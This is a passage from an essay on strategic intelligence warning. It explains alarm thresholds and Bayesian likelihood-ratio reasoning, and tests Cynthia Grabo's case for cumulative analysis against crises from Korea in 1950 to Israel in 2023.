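| 1,000 | 5.1 | 10.5 readings |

With weekly readings, the lowest level gives a false alarm about once a year and the highest about once in 19 years, but the highest delays a warning by about six more weeks. Whether the extra delay is worthwhile depends on what the warning is for. Six weeks could be most of the time a government has to call up its reserves. But if each alarm sends troops to the border, a false one every year could be expensive and might provoke the other side.

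Choosing an alarm level becomes harder when an office tracks many counts at once. With 100 weekly counts, the lowest level would produce two false alarms a week on average, and analysts would soon stop investigating them. The highest level would produce one every ten weeks.

The real false-alarm rate can be much higher than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes that one week's count does not affect the next. Military activity often comes in runs, so an exercise that brings extra trucks this week will probably bring some next week too. Bourazas gives an example in which a false alarm should occur once every 200 readings. When half of each reading's departure from normal carries over to the next, false alarms come every 38 readings instead. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the one before and apply the sum to the prediction errors. For this, the observer needs a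 long enough record of quiet weeks to learn what an ordinary exercise looks like.

Euan Davis also suggests checking how many measures are abnormal at the same time. One abnormal measure might not be serious, he writes, but as more appear together the warning analyst "inches closer to the edge of his chair". This works best when the measures have separate causes. A good harvest could put more trucks on the bridge and more wagons on the railway in the same week, so seeing both increases would be little more evidence than seeing one, whereas extra submarines at sea would add more. A cumulative sum is not enough to decide how much weight to give such different signs.

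The observer's sum can also change when the army's preparations have not. It will rise if a second observer joins her on the bridge and sees trucks that she used to miss. If she counts only new indications, it will shrink during a lull before an attack, so it would be better to count the trucks still parked near the border.

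## Turning accumulated indications into a probability

A warning file may contain a cancelled foreign visit, a hospital's order for beds and a defector's story about maps. These are too different to simply add up, so to combine them an analyst has to judge how strongly each one points towards an attack. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, then turns her judgements into overall odds. In the late 1960s the CIA tried the rule on evidence from two past crises, and Grabo thought the results partly favoured cumulative analysis.

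### Odds and likelihood ratios

If an analyst thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a state is preparing an attack, the odds are 25 to 75, or 1 to 3. People usually call this 3 to 1 against. When a report arrives, she asks how much more probable it would be if the state were preparing an attack than if it were not. That number is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

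The prior odds are the odds before the report, and the new odds become the prior odds for the next report. To turn odds into a probability, the analyst divides them by one plus the odds, so odds of 1/3 become (1/3) ÷ (4/3), or 25 percent.

Suppose hospitals near the border order extra beds. The analyst expects such a report in 50 of 100 cases where a state is preparing an attack, and in 40 of 100 where it is not. The likelihood ratio is 50/40, or 1.25. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The table starts at odds of 3 to 1 against and adds five independent reports, each with a ratio of 1.25.

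| Reports so far | Odds in favour of an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 5 | 1.02 | 50% |

The first report raises the probability by only about four points, and an editor could reasonably leave it out of a daily bulletin. Together, the five reports multiply the odds by about three and raise the probability of an attack to about 50 percent. The analyst gets the same answer whether she multiplies as each report arrives or all at once, as long as she keeps the running result.

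CIA analysts worked with evidence this weak. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an article in the agency's journal, considers whether Israel was planning an offensive against Syria. *Bayes Theorem at the CIA* (2020), an online account of the agency's experiments, works through one of the article's examples. The analyst starts with a 10 percent probability that Israel is planning an offensive, and then Israel's finance minister describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. If the remark is 99 percent likely when Israel is planning an offensive and 80 percent likely when it is not, the ratio of the two likelihoods is about 1.24 and the estimate rises to 12 percent.

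People who combine evidence by intuition tend to revise their estimates less than the rule requires. *A Theorem for Prediction*, a 1967 article by CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, describes experiments on this at the University of Michigan. Students drew poker chips from a box that was either 60 percent red and 40 percent blue or the reverse. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red box by 3/2, and each blue chip multiplies them by 2/3. After 12 red and 8 blue chips, the odds on the mostly red box are just over 5 to 1, but the students gave more cautious figures.

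Other participants read a scenario about a possible war and gave a likelihood ratio for each event in it. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war (95 percent), they typically said 2 to 1 (67 percent). Some of their caution may have been sensible, because events in a story, unlike draws from a box, can overlap in meaning.

### The Cuban and Korean calculations

The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence designed the agency's Cuban study in the summer of 1967. The study compared two hypotheses, that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba and that it would send more military aid but no such missiles. Starting from January 1962, the analysis set the initial odds at 10 to 1 against missiles, because the Soviet Union had never sent strategic missiles to another country and the many earlier reports of missiles in Cuba had not been borne out.

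The analysts then gave each later item of evidence a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating between 0 and 1. For reports that might be pure invention, they raised the ratio to the power of the rating. A rating of 1 leaves the ratio unchanged, and a rating of 0 turns it into 1, so the report doesn't affect the odds.

Zlotnick prints two sample entries. The first, with a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8, covers signs of friction between Castro and Moscow in the spring and summer of 1962, which seemed slightly less likely if missiles were on their way. The second, with a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and a reliability of 0.5, covers hints that Cuba would have new capabilities in September, including a remark that it would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases. After the adjustment for reliability, the first entry multiplies the odds by 0.86 and the second by 1.22, so together they raise the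 odds by only about 6 percent.

By mid-September the odds against missiles had fallen to 3 to 1, or slightly more in Grabo's account. By the end of the first week of October, a week before a U-2 photographed the missiles, the odds were even. The evidence had multiplied the odds in favor of missiles by about 3.3 in the eight and a half months to mid-September, and by another 3 in the next three weeks.

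The mid-September figure agreed with that month's national estimate, which judged Soviet missiles in Cuba unlikely. Sherman Kent, whose board drafted the estimate, admitted in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that "we came down on the wrong side." But if odds of 3 to 1 against were about right, there was still a one-in-four chance of missiles, so the estimators may have been unlucky as well as mistaken. The calculation would have been most useful for showing how quickly the odds were changing.

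The agency issued its Korean study, *Bayes' Theorem in the Korean War*, in July 1968, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk's article about a later trial. The study had three hypotheses: China would send more than 100,000 troops into full combat, intervene on a smaller scale, or send no combat troops. *Bayes Theorem at the CIA* explains that the study based its starting probabilities on the wording of intelligence reports of the time, with "almost certainly not" counted as 0.1 and "probably not" as 0.3. For 15 September 1950, this gave probabilities of 0.1 for large-scale intervention, 0.3 for limited intervention and 0.6 for none.

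By mid-November the probability of large-scale intervention had reached 0.75, or odds of 3:1 in favour. The rise from 1:9 to 3:1 multiplied the odds by 27, about as much as 15 independent reports would, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. The declassified copy blacks out much of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the individual ratios. While the question was still open, the CIA had reported "no convincing indications" that China intended to intervene on a full scale.

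Grabo thought that the analysts who had studied the Korean indications most thoroughly would have given even higher odds in mid-November, perhaps 5 to 1. She could not show this, because nobody had recorded numerical odds in 1950.

### How hindsight affects the odds

The people who assigned likelihood ratios to the Cuban evidence in 1967 knew that the missiles had arrived. Zlotnick explained in his 1970 paper, *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, that researchers had to read the old estimates and choose ratios that honestly reflected what analysts had thought at the time. That is difficult, and even a small bias matters because Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios together. If knowing the outcome raises each of ten ratios by 10 percent, the final odds will be about 2.6 times too high, and a probability that should have been 28 percent will come out as 50 percent.

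Grabo also worried about comparing a calculation made after a crisis with judgements made during it. Researchers cannot recreate the pressure and uncertainty of the time, so their method may look better than analysts' intuition only because the researchers had an easier job. She wanted a trial during a live crisis, but doubted that analysts would have time for the extra work.

Cuba and Korea also both ended in the event that the calculation was supposed to predict, so neither could reveal a false alarm.

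Live tests remove hindsight, but collecting enough surprises to study takes a long time. Zlotnick points out that next week's situation is usually much like today's, so most live tests will end without a surprise, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will produce one. If one issue in 100 produced a surprise, an office would have to follow about 2,000 issues to study 20 surprises.

### Five reports from one source

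The analyst could multiply the five ratios in the example because the reports were independent, meaning that once she assumes that an attack is coming, or assumes that it isn't, hearing one report does not make another more likely. Suppose she then discovers that all five trace back to one former rail clerk, who said the railway was setting aside tank wagons for the army. An attaché heard the clerk's story, a newspaper printed it and three foreign governments passed it on. She has one piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.25, so the probability of an attack is 29 percent instead of 50.

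Reports can also overlap partly. If the first has a ratio of 1.25 and the other four have ratios of only 1.05 each, the probability comes to about 34 percent.

The Cuban study dealt with this by counting events instead of reports. Several reports of one event counted as a single item, and the number of reports affected only its reliability rating. The analysts also merged events so closely connected that listing them separately would be double counting. For example, successive photographs of progress at one anti-aircraft site counted once, as did repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme.

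Zlotnick found that this left surprisingly few items. The agencies collected a huge amount about Cuba, but it covered comparatively few subjects. With so little separate evidence, the starting odds strongly influenced the result. The evidence from January to early October multiplied the odds by 10 in all, and the table applies that figure to different starting points.

| Odds against missiles in January 1962 | Probability of missiles in early October |
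|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 77% |
| 10 to 1 (the study's choice) | 50% |
| 30 to 1 | 25% |
| 100 to 1 | 9% |

The even odds therefore depend heavily on someone's opinion in January. Zlotnick suggested that the best an analyst could do might be to report how far the evidence had moved the odds since the starting date.

One source may also report several separate facts, and if he is lying about one, he may be lying about all of them. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a model of warning decisions that treats each source's credibility as an unknown shared by everything that source reports. If the rail clerk turns out to have made up his report of tank wagons, the analyst also trusts his story about fuel depots less.

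### Signs that did not appear

The absence of an expected indication also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst expects an army to cancel leave in 80 of 100 cases when it is preparing to attack and in 20 of 100 cases when it is not. Leave would then continue in 20 of 100 cases with preparation and 80 of 100 without, so the ratio for continued leave is 20/80, or 1/4. The five reports had brought the odds to about even, so continued leave would lower the probability of an attack to about 20 percent.

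That calculation assumes she knows leave is continuing. If she only lacks a report of a cancellation, and collectors would notice only 30 percent of cancellations, the lack of a report is much weaker evidence. She would expect a report in 24 of 100 real preparations and in 6 of 100 other cases. The ratio for no report is 76/94, or about 0.81, which lowers the probability only from 50 to 45 percent.

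Grabo worried that probability methods might neglect developments that had not happened. The calculation is the same for an absence as for any other evidence, but someone has to think of entering it. In the trial that Fisk describes, analysts judging the risk of a Soviet attack on China in September 1969 could list the absence of a Soviet reservist call-up or of increased propaganda against China.

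Silence can also point towards an attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to Pearl Harbor and concluded that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misinterpreted. A fleet that stops transmitting may be resting in port or hiding at sea, so the ratio depends on how often each produces silence.

### Evidence that ages or influences events

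The rule also assumes that the hypothesis stays the same while evidence accumulates, but governments change their minds. In the summer of 1962 Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them in July could not treat them as a promise about October. Zlotnick concluded that evidence about a government's current policy loses value over time. Analysts have to estimate the rate of decay when they enter an item, or review the old ratios later.

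Some evidence influences the outcome instead of reflecting it. In 1962, President Kennedy warned in public that his government would treat strategic missiles in Cuba as a very serious matter. An analyst applying the rule mechanically might reason that Kennedy was more likely to give such a warning if missiles were coming, and so raise the estimated odds that they were. But Kennedy presumably hoped his warning would make the Soviet Union less likely to send them.

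In such a case, Zlotnick advised the analyst to imagine that the odds had been even before the warning and to estimate what they would be after it. The new odds can serve as the likelihood ratio. The drawback is that she has to argue about the hypothesis again, whereas with this method she normally judges only the evidence.

### Disagreement over starting odds and reliability

The six analysts in the 1969 trial gave starting probabilities of 20, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 85 percent for a Soviet attack on China within the month. If all six had then accepted the five reports from the earlier example, each with a ratio of 1.25, the analysts at 20 percent would have moved to 43 percent and the one at 85 percent to 95 percent. They would still have disagreed, even though they had read the new evidence in the same way.

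A shared starting point can be just as fragile. In the Korean study, "almost certainly not" meant a probability of 10 percent. If it had meant 5 percent and nothing else had changed, the mid-November result would have been 59 percent instead of 75 percent.

Disagreements over reliability, such as those between order-of-battle specialists and warning analysts, are harder to settle. If a report has a ratio of 4 and the prior probability is 25 percent, the Cuban study's formula gives 50 percent for an analyst who rates the report's reliability at 0.8 and 31 percent for one who rates it at 0.2.

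The reasoning can also become circular. An analyst who thinks the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba is likely to doubt a refugee who claims to have seen one. She rates the report as unreliable, so it hardly changes the odds or her opinion. Zlotnick proposed that she set aside whether the refugee was right and ask how much more likely such unproven stories would be to appear if missiles were coming than if they were not. This solution is imperfect, but it lets a hundred such reports count for more than one. Grabo noticed that opinion can also enter more simply, because an analyst who is uncomfortable with the resulting odds can always go back and lower her ratios.

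For this reason Zlotnick wanted several calculations with different sets of figures. If most of the results agree, the disputed ratings matter little. If one plausible set gives a very different result, the analysts know which judgement to argue about.

### Explaining signs away one at a time

Likelihood ratios show how far an analyst can underestimate a threat by explaining each sign away separately. In the example of the five independent reports, peace remains more likely after each of the first four. If she therefore returns to 25 percent each time, her estimate is still 25 percent after the fifth, when the evidence supports 50. Her mistake is to treat a report that probably has an innocent explanation as if its likelihood ratio were exactly 1.

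The rarity of five reports coinciding in peacetime is not enough to show that preparations are real, because the same combination can also be rare during real preparations. If each report turns up independently in 40 percent of peaceful cases and 50 percent of real preparations, all five will turn up together in about 1 percent of peaceful cases and about 3 percent of real preparations. The odds depend on how these two percentages compare.

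An analyst is right to explain the signs away when one innocent cause accounts for all of them. Suppose the state holds a large exercise every spring, and the exercise produces each of the five signs as often as preparation for war does. If the analyst confirms that this year's exercise is under way, every ratio falls to 1 and the probability returns to 25 percent. But a state planning an attack may use an exercise as cover. If such states hold exercises in 60 of 100 cases and other states in 40 of 100, the exercise has a ratio of 1.5, and the probability is 33 percent.

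A harmless explanation for the signs, such as an exercise, needs evidence of its own, such as the dates of previous exercises, and it must account for the signs about as well as an attack would. The analyst can then look for things an exercise would not require, such as large stocks of blood at field hospitals. Three unrelated explanations for three signs are weaker than one confirmed exercise that accounts for them all, because each of the three has to be true separately.

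Zlotnick describes a harder case, in which a big power threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. "No invasion" covers two possibilities, since the big power may apply strong pressure without invading, or may do neither. Earlier threats and alerts have already made the second unlikely. The troop movements fit pressure almost as well as invasion, so they seem to add little just when the crisis is at its height.

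The table uses invented figures to show how this happens. The threats and the troop movements are each as likely under invasion as under pressure, but only a tenth as likely under neither.

| Stage | Invasion | Pressure only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| After threats and alerts | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| After troop movements | 33% | 65% | 2% |

If the analyst has already raised the chance of invasion from 10 to 27 percent because of the threats, she is right to change it only slightly for the troop movements. But invasion stays half as likely as pressure, so no number of similar signs could raise its probability above one in three. To go higher, she needs evidence that is more common before an invasion than when a state is only applying pressure.

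Grabo reasoned that Bayes' theorem should give the highest odds of an attack where there is the most reliable evidence of a military build-up and hostile politics, so it seemed to favour cumulative analysis. This is true only to the extent that the indications distinguish an attack from a bluff or a precaution, and even a large number of them may not. Grabo also doubted that the method would protect analysts from deception.

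### Method and exact numbers

Grabo thought it hardly mattered whether a calculation ended at 65 or 75 percent. The benefit came from breaking the problem into separate indications, examining each one and finding exactly where people disagreed. She believed analysts could do this without the mathematics, and that precise percentages were worse than none if the process behind them was "slipshod or inexact."

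A ten-point difference in probability may be unimportant, partly because the decision also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose the loss from an attack on unprepared forces would be ten times the expense of an alert, and the alert would prevent that loss. The alert is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds 10 percent, so 65 and 75 percent lead to the same decision, but a change from 9 to 11 percent would alter it. Blum and Paté-Cornell include these consequences in their model, together with the time needed to respond, and let the analyst choose in each period whether to alert or wait. They found that the probabilities of different attacks in December 1941 were relatively low, but that the consequences were serious enough that the calculation might have been useful. Their illustration also relies on hindsight, and they assume that the analyst and the decision-maker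 weigh the consequences in the same way.

The 1969 trial is a better test because nobody knew the outcome. In August, several intelligence officers had warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Each week in September, six senior analysts from different CIA offices directly estimated the probability of an attack and listed the events that had influenced them. The organisers combined these events into one list without duplicates. Each analyst then judged how likely each event was to have happened, and how likely it would be with and without a coming attack. The organisers used these answers to calculate a second estimate.

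The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated estimates had always been lower than the direct ones, and so closer to the outcome. This is weak support for the mathematics, because halving the analysts' direct estimates would also have brought them closer, and the same low figures would have looked worse if an attack had come. Fisk did not claim that the trial proved the method was a better way to forecast.

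The trial gives firmer support to Grabo's view of the process. When it began, the analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could tell who was right because there was no record of what each had considered. Afterwards anyone could see that one analyst thought the Soviet premier's September visit to Beijing was irrelevant, while another thought it was a strong sign that there would be no war. The analysts also discovered that they disagreed about whether some events had happened at all. Two participants wrote that the meetings had brought out information and arguments they might otherwise have missed.

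Later CIA work on the Middle East was less encouraging. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes it as the most complex and least satisfying of three studies, and includes reservations about where the method applies. A warning office would most want a reliable probability for problems like hostilities in the Middle East.

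## How the claim fares against historical cases

Researchers can test Grabo's analytical claim by asking, for each crisis, what had accumulated in the files, what the latest reports showed, and what analysts concluded. It is harder to say whether reading the whole file would have changed their conclusion. Analysts can misread a complete file, so a failed warning does not by itself support Grabo.

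### Korea in 1950

Chinese forces began moving north soon after American and other UN troops entered the Korean War in the summer of 1950. By late July, Grabo writes, it was clear that a large part of China's Fourth Field Army had left the far south of the country, but nobody could say where it had gone. Some of the troops might have stopped in Fukien, the province opposite Taiwan, and others might have gone on to Manchuria, which borders Korea. More reports came in during August, including some of troop trains running north day and night.

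Warning analysts wanted to report that a major build-up in Manchuria was likely, but the order-of-battle specialists who reviewed the wording replied that there was too little evidence to place any particular unit there. Until the end of August, the specialists did not let analysts write in the watch reports that any part of the Fourth Field Army had reached Manchuria. They also vetoed attempts to say that "major elements" might be there. Around early October, they accepted that parts of six armies had arrived. Grabo estimates that their rules delayed warning of the build-up by at least six weeks. Even in late November, the Chinese force in Manchuria was probably at least twice as large as most estimates.

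Other signs appeared in the autumn. On 3 October, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. Most people took this for a bluff. On 15 October, President Truman and General MacArthur, the UN commander, both arrived at their meeting on Wake Island with assessments that Chinese intervention was unlikely. UN forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea on about 26 October, and soon had prisoners and knew which units they faced. In early November, Chinese propaganda shifted to all-out support for North Korea.

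A fuller review would probably have changed the judgement in August or September, when many reports pointed to Manchuria but none identified a unit. By November it would have mattered less. On 15 November, the interagency committee responsible for warning reached a judgement that Grabo calls a substantial warning of major intervention, though less clear than it might have been. Between then and the start of the Chinese offensive on 26 November, nobody ordered the UN forces to stop advancing towards the Chinese border or to prepare defences. Grabo admits that no one can say who read the judgement or how many believed it.

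Korea therefore supports her analytical claim better than her institutional one. The specialists delayed the warning because they applied strict rules of proof that worked well enough in peacetime, not because they were too busy with daily bulletins. People with long experience of China were the most resistant to the idea that it would intervene, and many Americans could not believe that a poorly equipped army would take on the United States.

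### Cuba in 1962

US analysts who studied the Soviet Union had been noticing oddities in its behaviour since early 1962, including signs that Moscow expected a Berlin settlement that year. Latin America analysts followed the arms shipments to Cuba and the refugees' stories. The latest reports in September described anti-aircraft missiles and other weapons that could be defensive, and that month's national estimate judged strategic missiles unlikely.

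Grabo thinks the agencies were slow to see what was coming in large part because they failed to connect events in the Soviet Union, Germany and Cuba. If analysts had considered the evidence together, they might have asked why Moscow expected to get its way over Berlin and what it was planning that would strengthen its position. Some of the basic research was also late. In the week between the discovery of the missiles and the President's announcement, the Latin America group rushed to do much of its work on where in Cuba the Soviet forces might be active.

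But even a combined file would have had a large gap. The Soviet Union sent thousands of troops to Cuba, with the equipment for whole missile regiments, and no rumour of its preparations at home reached the West. The United States relied almost entirely on watching ships at sea and the island itself. A fuller review could have raised suspicion, much as the CIA's later calculation put the odds at even by a week before the decisive photographs. It might have led to an earlier flight, but it could not have shown that the missiles were there.

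The Cuban case supports the institutional claim only indirectly. The agencies had divided their analysts by region, which could have kept the evidence apart even without daily deadlines.

### Czechoslovakia and Romania in 1968

The Soviet Union spent the spring and summer of 1968 trying to bring Czechoslovakia's reforming Communist government back into line. Some of the Soviet units that invaded in August had moved to the border in early May and stayed there. In June, Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia for what Moscow called an exercise. In late July, the Soviet Union mobilised more forces, took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest, and began sending divisions into Poland. Within three days, half a dozen travellers had reported heavy troop movements across the Polish border. The number of Soviet divisions in Poland rose from the usual two to eleven or twelve,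 more than even the warning analysts would have accepted at the time.

The evidence from May looks more complete now than it did then. Grabo notes that US intelligence did not detect the call-up of reservists that had filled out the units on the border.

Early August is a better test, and probably the clearest case in which the full record and the latest news supported different conclusions. The latest news was reassuring because the two governments had reached a political agreement and no attack had followed. But supplies were still moving forward, and the Soviet Union did not announce the end of its "rear services exercise" until 10 August. Grabo writes that the military evidence did not justify the relaxation in Washington. Someone who reread the record from May onwards would have seen that the troops had not left and that their supplies were still increasing.

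However, a fuller review would not have persuaded everyone. In a study written after the invasion, Grabo describes two camps among the analysts in mid-July. One believed that the Soviet Union had matured since crushing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 and would not risk its improving relations with the United States, so these analysts tended to interpret each new deployment as pressure. The other believed that Moscow would use any means to keep control of Czechoslovakia, and saw the same deployments as preparation for an invasion.

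Grabo thought the supplies should have settled the argument. A government can move divisions to a border to frighten a neighbour, but she saw no conceivable need for so large a logistic effort except to invade. In the terms of the previous section, the supplies had a higher likelihood ratio than the troops.

Some important reports apparently never reached senior officials, partly because there were too many to pass on. Daily reporting also repeated Soviet descriptions of the summer's "exercises" as if they were accurate, although Grabo says the forces held no real exercises all summer. Both facts fit the institutional claim, but Grabo thought that errors of judgement probably contributed more to the failure than the volume of material did.

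After the invasion, some officials feared that Romania would be next. The lack of evidence of a Soviet build-up on the Romanian border should have calmed them. The agencies had just watched the Soviet Union prepare to invade a neighbour and had detected the movement into Poland within days, so they had reason to think they would notice at least part of a similar effort against Romania.

Invented figures show how much the absence of a visible build-up could matter. Suppose an official puts the chance of an invasion of Romania at 25 percent, and the agencies then see no build-up. If they would miss the build-up for a real invasion only 10 percent of the time, and would see none in 95 percent of cases where no invasion was coming, the chance falls to about 3 percent. It would fall much less if collectors could see little of the border.

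Romania is a useful case because a full review would have made officials less alarmed. Their fear came from the most recent shock, which affected them much as a dramatic new report might have.

### Hungary in 1956 and Berlin in 1961

When Hungarians revolted in late October 1956, the Soviet Union sent troops in over virtually every road and railway from the neighbouring Soviet districts. There was little earlier evidence of this operation to accumulate, because the revolt had taken Moscow by surprise. The latest reports contained almost everything an analyst could know, so reviewing the previous months would probably have added little.

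Combining fragmentary reports still helped. Romania suddenly banned official Western travel to the rail centres north of Bucharest, and several sources reported Soviet troop trains moving north-west through the country. Grabo says that warning analysts were willing to infer from this that troops from the Soviet Union's Odessa district were probably on their way to Hungary, but order-of-battle specialists refused to accept it. About six months later, someone identified the unit number of an Odessa division in Hungary, and the specialists immediately accepted that the division was there. The warning analysts had combined reports from different places a few days apart, which requires a broad view of the evidence but not a file built up over a long period.

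The closure of the Berlin sector border on 13 August 1961 fits Grabo's claim less well. Refugees were leaving East Germany through Berlin in enormous numbers, and analysts expected the communist authorities to respond. They studied the indications carefully, and these suggested that East Germany would keep its citizens from reaching Berlin by closing the border between the city and the surrounding countryside. That would have been less drastic and less effective, and it would not have violated the four-power agreements on the city. Instead, East Germany closed the border inside Berlin, after preparing to do so almost within sight of Western patrols.

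In this case, another review of the same file would probably have produced the same wrong answer. The agencies expected a leak from East Berlin, but none came. Grabo concludes that analysts should assume far more is going on than they can see. This is sensible advice, but analysts cannot use it to predict which hidden action to expect.

Grabo later wrote, in hindsight, that the probability of the closure "was actually very high; it was just that we did not know this." This is true in the sense that the East German government had presumably already decided on it. But a warning analyst can judge probability only from the available evidence, which by Grabo's own account pointed elsewhere.

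### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002, a US national estimate concluded that Iraq was continuing its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The agencies seemed to have accumulated a great deal of evidence. US forces and UN inspectors had found real weapons programmes during and after the 1991 Gulf War, and over the next decade analysts added reports of suspicious purchases and Iraqi obstruction. However, much of the information predated late 1998, so the latest reports contributed less than the size of the file suggested.

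Kerr and colleagues describe several ways this material came to look stronger than it was. Technical analysts naturally tended to assemble scattered pieces into a coherent programme, and then to treat the programme as a finished capability. The clandestine service sometimes described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought several people had confirmed a report when only one had. Some key information from foreign intelligence services was false. Judgements that began with many qualifications gradually became accepted facts.

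The agencies also asked collectors the wrong questions. At about the time of the estimate, a CIA centre published a detailed list of what analysts still needed to know about Iraq's weapons. The centre assumed that the programmes were active and asked for the missing details. Nobody treated the gaps as a reason to doubt that the programmes existed. Grabo's method carries the same danger, because an analyst who asks collectors to fill the gaps in an indicator list may get back mostly the kind of information she expects.

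Iraq shows that a large file built up over years can mislead badly, but it is less clear that a fuller review would have made matters worse. An analyst who listed every item by date and original source should have noticed how little good evidence dated from after 1998 and how many reports came from the same people. Kerr and colleagues think a broader study of the country might have made the gaps more evident. Such a review would probably have lowered the agencies' confidence without leading them to the right answer, since a secretive government can hardly prove that it has no weapons.

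Daily reporting added to the error. According to the WMD Commission, the President's daily briefings before the Iraq war overstated the case through "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data." A busy reader may mistake one doubtful report that appears in several briefings for several reports. The commission also advised the new Director of National Intelligence not to attend every briefing, because the agencies' long-term needs would suffer if current intelligence took up all the director's time.

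The same agencies forecast fairly accurately how Iraq's ethnic and tribal groups would react to the war, although they had little hard information. Kerr and colleagues credit the regional expertise that analysts had developed over many years. Such expertise fits what Grabo meant by a solid understanding of the adversary better than a thick file of unchecked reports does.

An untested assumption can also hide a real threat. Jack Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002) reports that for a year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon. They assumed that Iraq would need several years to recover from its long war with Iran, and they rarely examined this assumption because so many of them shared it. The agencies also failed to foresee India's nuclear tests in 1998, which came soon after the election of a government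 that had promised to conduct them. Two official reviews criticised analysts and managers for failing to test their assumptions. One also blamed pressure on analysts to be quick, brief and decisive, which gives Grabo's institutional claim some support from outside her profession.

### Ukraine in 2022 and Israel in 2023

According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), American and British intelligence warned their governments of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months before it came in February 2022. The evidence grew in stages. Russian officials had spoken openly of annexing Ukrainian territory. Russia then mobilised and moved large forces towards the border from its central and western military districts. On 19 February, days before the first bombardment, it was setting up field hospitals near the border.

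In Copple's view, the German and French governments were caught off guard because they refused to believe that President Putin was serious. The disagreement between governments resembles the split among US analysts over Czechoslovakia, except that the two camps were in different capitals. But Copple's account is brief and does not compare the intelligence each government had, so Berlin and Paris may have seen less.

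The success also does not show how much the older evidence contributed. By late February, an analyst who read only that week's reports might have expected an attack, because they mentioned field hospitals, which an army on exercise has little need of. The judgement made three months earlier is better evidence for cumulative analysis, since it came before the last and most obvious preparations. Copple does not say how the agencies reached it, and they may have relied on an exceptional source. The agencies have presented their forecast as an ideal case, so a more independent account would help.

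Before the war of October 1973, Israel expected clear signs of an Egyptian attack 48 hours ahead, in time to mobilise its reserves. Egypt had held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, partly to get Israeli analysts used to seeing troops there. About a week before the war, it announced that it was calling up reservists for the latest exercise, and it later said it had released 20,000 of them. Israeli analysts compared the build-up with several years of records and were misled because Egypt had deliberately created a false baseline.

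Israeli intelligence was also watching for the wrong steps. It monitored Egypt's airfields because Egyptian doctrine called for a war to begin with heavy air strikes. But Egypt had concluded that its aircraft would suffer unacceptable losses, and planned to send ground forces across the canal first. An indicator list based on doctrine can fail in this way whenever the adversary changes its plan.

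After the war, the Agranat Commission, an official inquiry, recommended that Israeli intelligence give dissenting opinions more room. Yet something similar happened before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Copple writes that Israeli intelligence had a report of the attack plan, known as Jericho Wall, 14 months beforehand. Officials in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". They assumed that Hamas could not carry out such an operation and that Israel's likely response would deter it.

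In *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”* (Bar, 2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer describes Israel's knowledge of Hamas as almost unprecedented, and points to how quickly Israel used it once the war began. But this detailed tactical knowledge contributed too little to the strategic judgement of what Hamas intended.

A regular review might have helped. Analysts could have kept the plan on file as unconfirmed and compared it each month with Hamas's training and equipment to check whether the group was gaining the abilities they thought it lacked. But neither Copple nor Bar gives a dated list of the later signs, so we cannot say what the review would have found. The case is much better evidence that analysts disbelieved the information they had than that they failed to collect it.

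### Failing to combine, to believe and to act

Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that the common practice of calling a warning either a success or a failure hides too much, and rates separately whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether the message got through, and whether decision-makers were receptive. Each can succeed in part. Testing Grabo's claim also requires separating two ways the analysis can fail, because analysts may not combine the evidence, or may combine it and not believe what it suggests.

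| Case | Would a fuller review have changed the judgement? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, August and September 1950 | Probably | Strict rules kept likely troop movements out of reports |
| Korea, November 1950 | Not by much | Nobody acted on the warning |
| Cuba, 1962 | It might have raised suspicion earlier | Two groups did not combine their evidence |
| Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | For some analysts | Many did not believe that Moscow would invade |
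| Romania, late 1968 | Probably, by reducing the alarm | Officials gave too little weight to the missing build-up |
| Hungary, 1956 | Probably not | There was too little time |
| Berlin, 1961 | Probably not | The evidence pointed to a different action |
| Iraq, 2002 | It might have reduced confidence | Analysts did not test their assumptions and sources |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Unclear for Germany and France | Both governments doubted Russia's intentions |
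| Israel, 2023 | Unclear | Officials dismissed the plan as beyond Hamas |

Disbelief is a more common problem in these cases than a failure to combine evidence. Grabo similarly thinks that warning has failed more often because people misunderstood the adversary's politics than because they lacked military evidence. When she mentioned her planned book to a leading US authority on warning, the expert saw little to write about, because "People just will not believe their indications."

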